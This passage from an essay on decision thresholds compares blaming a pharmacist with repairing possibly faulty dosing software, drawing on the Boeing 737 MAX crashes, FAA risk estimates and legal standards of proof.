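The table adds a third decision, retraining without any disciplinary record. All the cost ratios are invented.

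| Decision | Cost of acting wrongly, compared with wrongly failing to act | Probability needed | Probability on the evidence | Act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blame the pharmacist | 9 to 1 | Human error above 90% | 82% | No |
| Offer the pharmacist retraining | 1 to 1 | Human error above 50% | 82% | Yes |
| Repair the software | 1 to 20 | System fault above about 5% | 18% | Yes |

The hospital can therefore fix a system that was probably working and decline to blame a pharmacist who probably made a mistake. These decisions are consistent because neither is a finding about what happened.

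The case for blame is weaker than it looks from the table, because 82 per cent is the probability of a misreading, and blame also requires carelessness. If three in four such misreadings were careless, the probability that this pharmacist was careless would be 0.82 × 0.75, or about 62 per cent.

The case for repair also has a weakness, because nobody has identified the fault and the engineers might fix the wrong thing. If their work had only an even chance of removing a real fault, the threshold would roughly double to 10 per cent, which is still below 18 per cent.

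Better tests could reverse the decision on blame. If they could detect 60 per cent of real faults instead of 10, the probability of human error would be 91 per cent, just above the threshold. A hospital should be uneasy about ending someone's career over one percentage point, especially when the figure depends on a doubtful prior. The decision to repair would not change, because a 9 per cent chance of a fault is still enough to justify it.

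### The Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018 Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had sent false readings to MCAS, software that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times as the pilots tried to pull it up. Boeing had removed MCAS from the pilots' manual with the approval of the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), so most crews did not know the software existed.

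The fullest account of what followed is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff. It found that Boeing and the FAA were quick to blame the pilots. Indonesian investigators published a preliminary report on 27 November, before they had recovered the cockpit voice recorder. The report, which a briefing for the U.S. House of Representatives (2019) summarises, contained no analysis, but it recorded that crews had reported faults on the aircraft since 26 October, that mechanics had worked on it and judged it ready to fly, and that the previous crew had landed safely. These early facts made the crash look like the result of poor maintenance and a crew that could not do what another crew had done.

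Maintenance may well have contributed, since the House Committee staff counted at least three missed opportunities to catch the faulty sensor. But it was still unsafe that one bad sensor could set off the software repeatedly.

The FAA did not rule out a system fault. It had already decided that MCAS needed a design change when it issued an emergency directive on 7 November. In the meantime, it relied on pilots. The directive told them to use an existing procedure if the aircraft kept trimming its nose down. It did not mention MCAS, because the FAA had deleted the name from a draft, thinking an unfamiliar term might confuse crews in an emergency.

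On 3 December FAA staff estimated that there would be 15.4 crashes and 2,921 deaths if Boeing never fixed the software, according to The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA’s faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*. The estimate covered a planned fleet of 4,800 aircraft over about 30 years, which works out to roughly one crash every two years. It was based on the assumption that only one crew in 100 would fail to respond correctly. The committee's chair, Peter DeFazio, said that the other 99 were supposed to react within 10 seconds to a "cacophony" of alarms, according to AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019).

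A rough calculation helps explain why the FAA let the aircraft fly. Spread evenly over the fleet's life, 15.4 crashes is about one for every 9,400 aircraft-years. The fleet had 387 aircraft by March 2019, and the FAA expected a fix by July. Eight months of flying by 387 aircraft is 258 aircraft-years, which gives about a 3 per cent chance of a crash before the fix. An official might have thought that too low to justify grounding the fleet. But if one crew in ten would fail, the chance would be about 24 per cent.

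So a lot depended on the pilots, and the evidence about them was poor. Two crews had apparently faced the problem on the Lion Air aircraft, and one had crashed. The sample is tiny, and people were examining it only because a crew had failed, but it hardly supports a success rate of 99 in 100. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation, and had called the result "catastrophic". In its guidance, the FAA assumed a response in four seconds. Boeing could find no record of telling the FAA about the test.

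Blaming the Lion Air crew made the assumption easier to accept, because if those pilots were unusually poor, other crews would probably cope. In February 2019 Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of safety, and his colleagues described the crash to DeFazio as a "one-off". Bahrami later told House Committee staff that pilots were "part of the system", and that he had not known the details of the risk estimate.

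On 10 March Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, another 737 MAX, crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board. MCAS had again responded to a false sensor reading. Regulators in China, Britain, Australia and several other countries grounded the aircraft within two days, while the FAA said it lacked the data to justify doing so. On 13 March Boeing showed FAA officials how closely the two flights' tracks matched. Boeing also told them that a part found at the crash site showed the wing flaps had been up, a condition for MCAS to activate. The FAA then grounded the fleet.

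MarketBeat's *FAA overruled engineers, let Boeing Max keep flying* (2023) describes a government inspector general's finding that FAA engineers in Seattle recommended grounding the aircraft during the investigation. One preliminary analysis suggested a 25 per cent chance of another accident within 60 days, or about 3 per cent for each week of waiting. FAA managers did not review the analysis because it lacked detailed flight data. AVweb notes that early information also suggested the second accident might not involve MCAS. HSToday reports that the inspector general found the FAA had broadly followed its own process.

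The decision rule does not prove that the FAA should have grounded the 737 MAX in December, because grounding was so expensive. 2LT's *Some US FAA staff said Boeing 737 MAX should be grounded* puts the cost to Boeing of the eventual 20-month grounding at more than $20 billion. But cheaper precautions had much lower thresholds. The FAA could have named MCAS in its directive, required simulator training, or asked Boeing to pause deliveries. Boeing instead delivered nearly 150 more aircraft between the two crashes, and in January 2019 it proposed that pilots learn about MCAS only from written material.

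### Faults that come in copies

A pharmacist who misreads a screen endangers their own patients, but a software fault endangers patients at every hospital using the same version. The supplier can usually repair every copy with one update. The harm a missed fault can do therefore grows with the number of copies, while the work needed to repair it stays about the same.

Suppose an update to fix a suspected fault costs the supplier £100,000, and a real fault would do £50,000 of harm in each hospital before somebody else discovered it. With an 18 per cent chance of a fault, the expected harm is £9,000 per hospital. The update is not worth its cost if only one hospital uses the software, but it is worthwhile with 12 hospitals, because the expected harm is then £108,000. With 42 hospitals, a real fault would do £2.1 million of harm, which is £2 million more than the cost of the update. That £2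 million is twenty times the £100,000 wasted if there is no fault. This is the twenty-to-one ratio used above, so a 5 per cent chance of a fault is enough to justify the update.

The hospital where the overdose happened might look at its own costs and reasonably decide to do nothing. Someone who knows about the incident has to add up the costs for all the hospitals. If the hospital closes the case as human error, the supplier and the other hospitals may never hear of it.

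More copies also provide more evidence. If 42 hospitals have run the software for years without a similar overdose, a common fault is less likely, provided that staff would have recognised and reported one. The fault may also come from one hospital's local settings. It would then not affect the other 41, so the low threshold would not apply to it.

The number of copies of a system can grow quickly during an investigation, as it did with the 737 MAX. The AI model behind a dosing system can also spread quickly, since one provider can serve many suppliers at once and add customers without building anything. A decision to leave a suspected fault alone should therefore have an expiry date, because a threshold worked out for 12 hospitals will be too high once there are 42.

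### Disputed costs

Nobody can say exactly how much worse it is to blame an innocent pharmacist than to clear a careless one. *Re-thinking the criminal standard of proof* reports that after more than half a century of work, legal scholars still disagree about how to value the four possible trial outcomes, and even about which equations to use. The harms from a hospital's wrong finding are no easier to compare. The pharmacist could lose a career, future patients could die, and the supplier would lose money.

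The decision often doesn't depend on exactly how bad each error is. With 82 per cent against 18, blame is the wrong choice if wrongful blame is more than about 4.6 times (82 ÷ 18) as bad as wrongful clearance. Repair is the right choice if missing a fault is more than about 4.6 times as bad as an unnecessary repair. People who disagree about whether these ratios are 6 or 60 can therefore still agree on what to do.

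Any standard of proof implies a ratio between how bad a wrong finding is and how bad a missed one is, even if nobody states it. Someone who applies the ATSB's 66 per cent, for example, is in effect treating a wrong finding as about twice as bad as a missed one.

A more serious worry is who chooses the ratios. A supplier investigating its own software might rate an unnecessary repair as a disaster, and a hospital might care more about its own reputation than about one employee's. The supplier and hospital should agree on the ratios with pharmacists and patients and publish them before an incident, when nobody knows whose case they will be used to decide.

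The probabilities can be as uncertain as the costs. The National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022) found that the FAA compared its risk estimates with its thresholds without fully accounting for uncertainty. A figure like 15.4 crashes looks precise even when it depends on a guess about pilots. Investigators should give a range and check whether the decision changes within it.

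### Why courts keep fixed standards

Courts have mostly declined to adjust their standards to the cost of a wrong finding. Ross observes in *The Philosophy of Legal Proof* that courts use the same criminal standard for petty theft as for war crimes. Tribe argued in *Trial by Mathematics* (1971) that the usefulness of numerical methods in trials had been greatly exaggerated and that they conflicted with other important values. He feared that jurors impressed by formulas would see their job as mechanical and neglect its human side.

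A standard that rises with what a person stands to lose can also be unfair, because a famous surgeon might get more protection than an agency worker accused of the same mistake. An investigating body can treat them alike by setting one fixed threshold for each type of finding.

A probability can also be high without any evidence about the particular person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a puzzle in which 99 of 100 prisoners in a yard attack a guard, and nobody can tell which one held back. A prisoner chosen at random is 99 per cent likely to be guilty, yet most people think it would be wrong to convict him on that figure alone. The pharmacist's 82 per cent is the same sort of statistic, and even 95 per cent would not be evidence about this particular pharmacist.

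That is a good reason to treat the threshold as a minimum for blame, but a much weaker objection to using it for repairs. Software has no right to individual justice, and an engineer can replace a part because parts of that type often fail.

### Explaining two standards to the public

If a hospital repairs its software but blames nobody, some people will conclude that the software caused the overdose, and others that the hospital is protecting its staff. The supplier may refuse to make the repair if it expects a court to treat the repair as an admission of fault.

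The public has some experience of different standards of proof. A criminal court acquitted O. J. Simpson of murder in 1995, and a victim's family later won a civil claim against him over the same killing. Plenty of people found that strange, but it takes only a sentence to explain that the civil court required less proof. A hospital could say just as briefly that the pharmacist probably misread the screen, that the evidence is too weak to blame anyone, and that a smaller chance of a software fault is enough to justify a repair.

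Publishing the repair notice separately, without mentioning the pharmacist, would help. A single standard would be simpler, but setting it at 90 per cent would leave many dangerous faults in place, and setting it at 5 per cent would mean blaming almost everyone.

### Keeping useful systems running

A low threshold for suspecting a system could do harm if every suspicion led to its withdrawal. Pharmacists would presumably make more errors without the dosing system. Suppose that checking the software would take two months, and that in that time suspending a sound system would lead to six extra overdoses, while running a faulty one would lead to ten. The threshold for suspending it is then 6 ÷ (6 + 10), or 37.5 per cent, so an 18 per cent chance of a fault is not enough.

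The hospital can still repair the system while it runs, and add a maximum-dose limit. If the limit prevented most of the ten overdoses, the case for suspension would be even weaker. Unlike the losses from a repair, the losses from suspension also grow with every hospital that uses the system, so having more copies doesn't lower the threshold for suspension the way it does for repair.

Withdrawal can also be brief when inspectors know what to look for. In January 2024 the FAA grounded 171 Boeing 737-9 MAX aircraft within hours of an incident over Portland, Oregon. Later that month it approved an inspection and maintenance process for returning each aircraft to service. An unexplained fault in an AI model may be much harder to inspect for, so it is more important to be able to limit the system's doses without switching it off.
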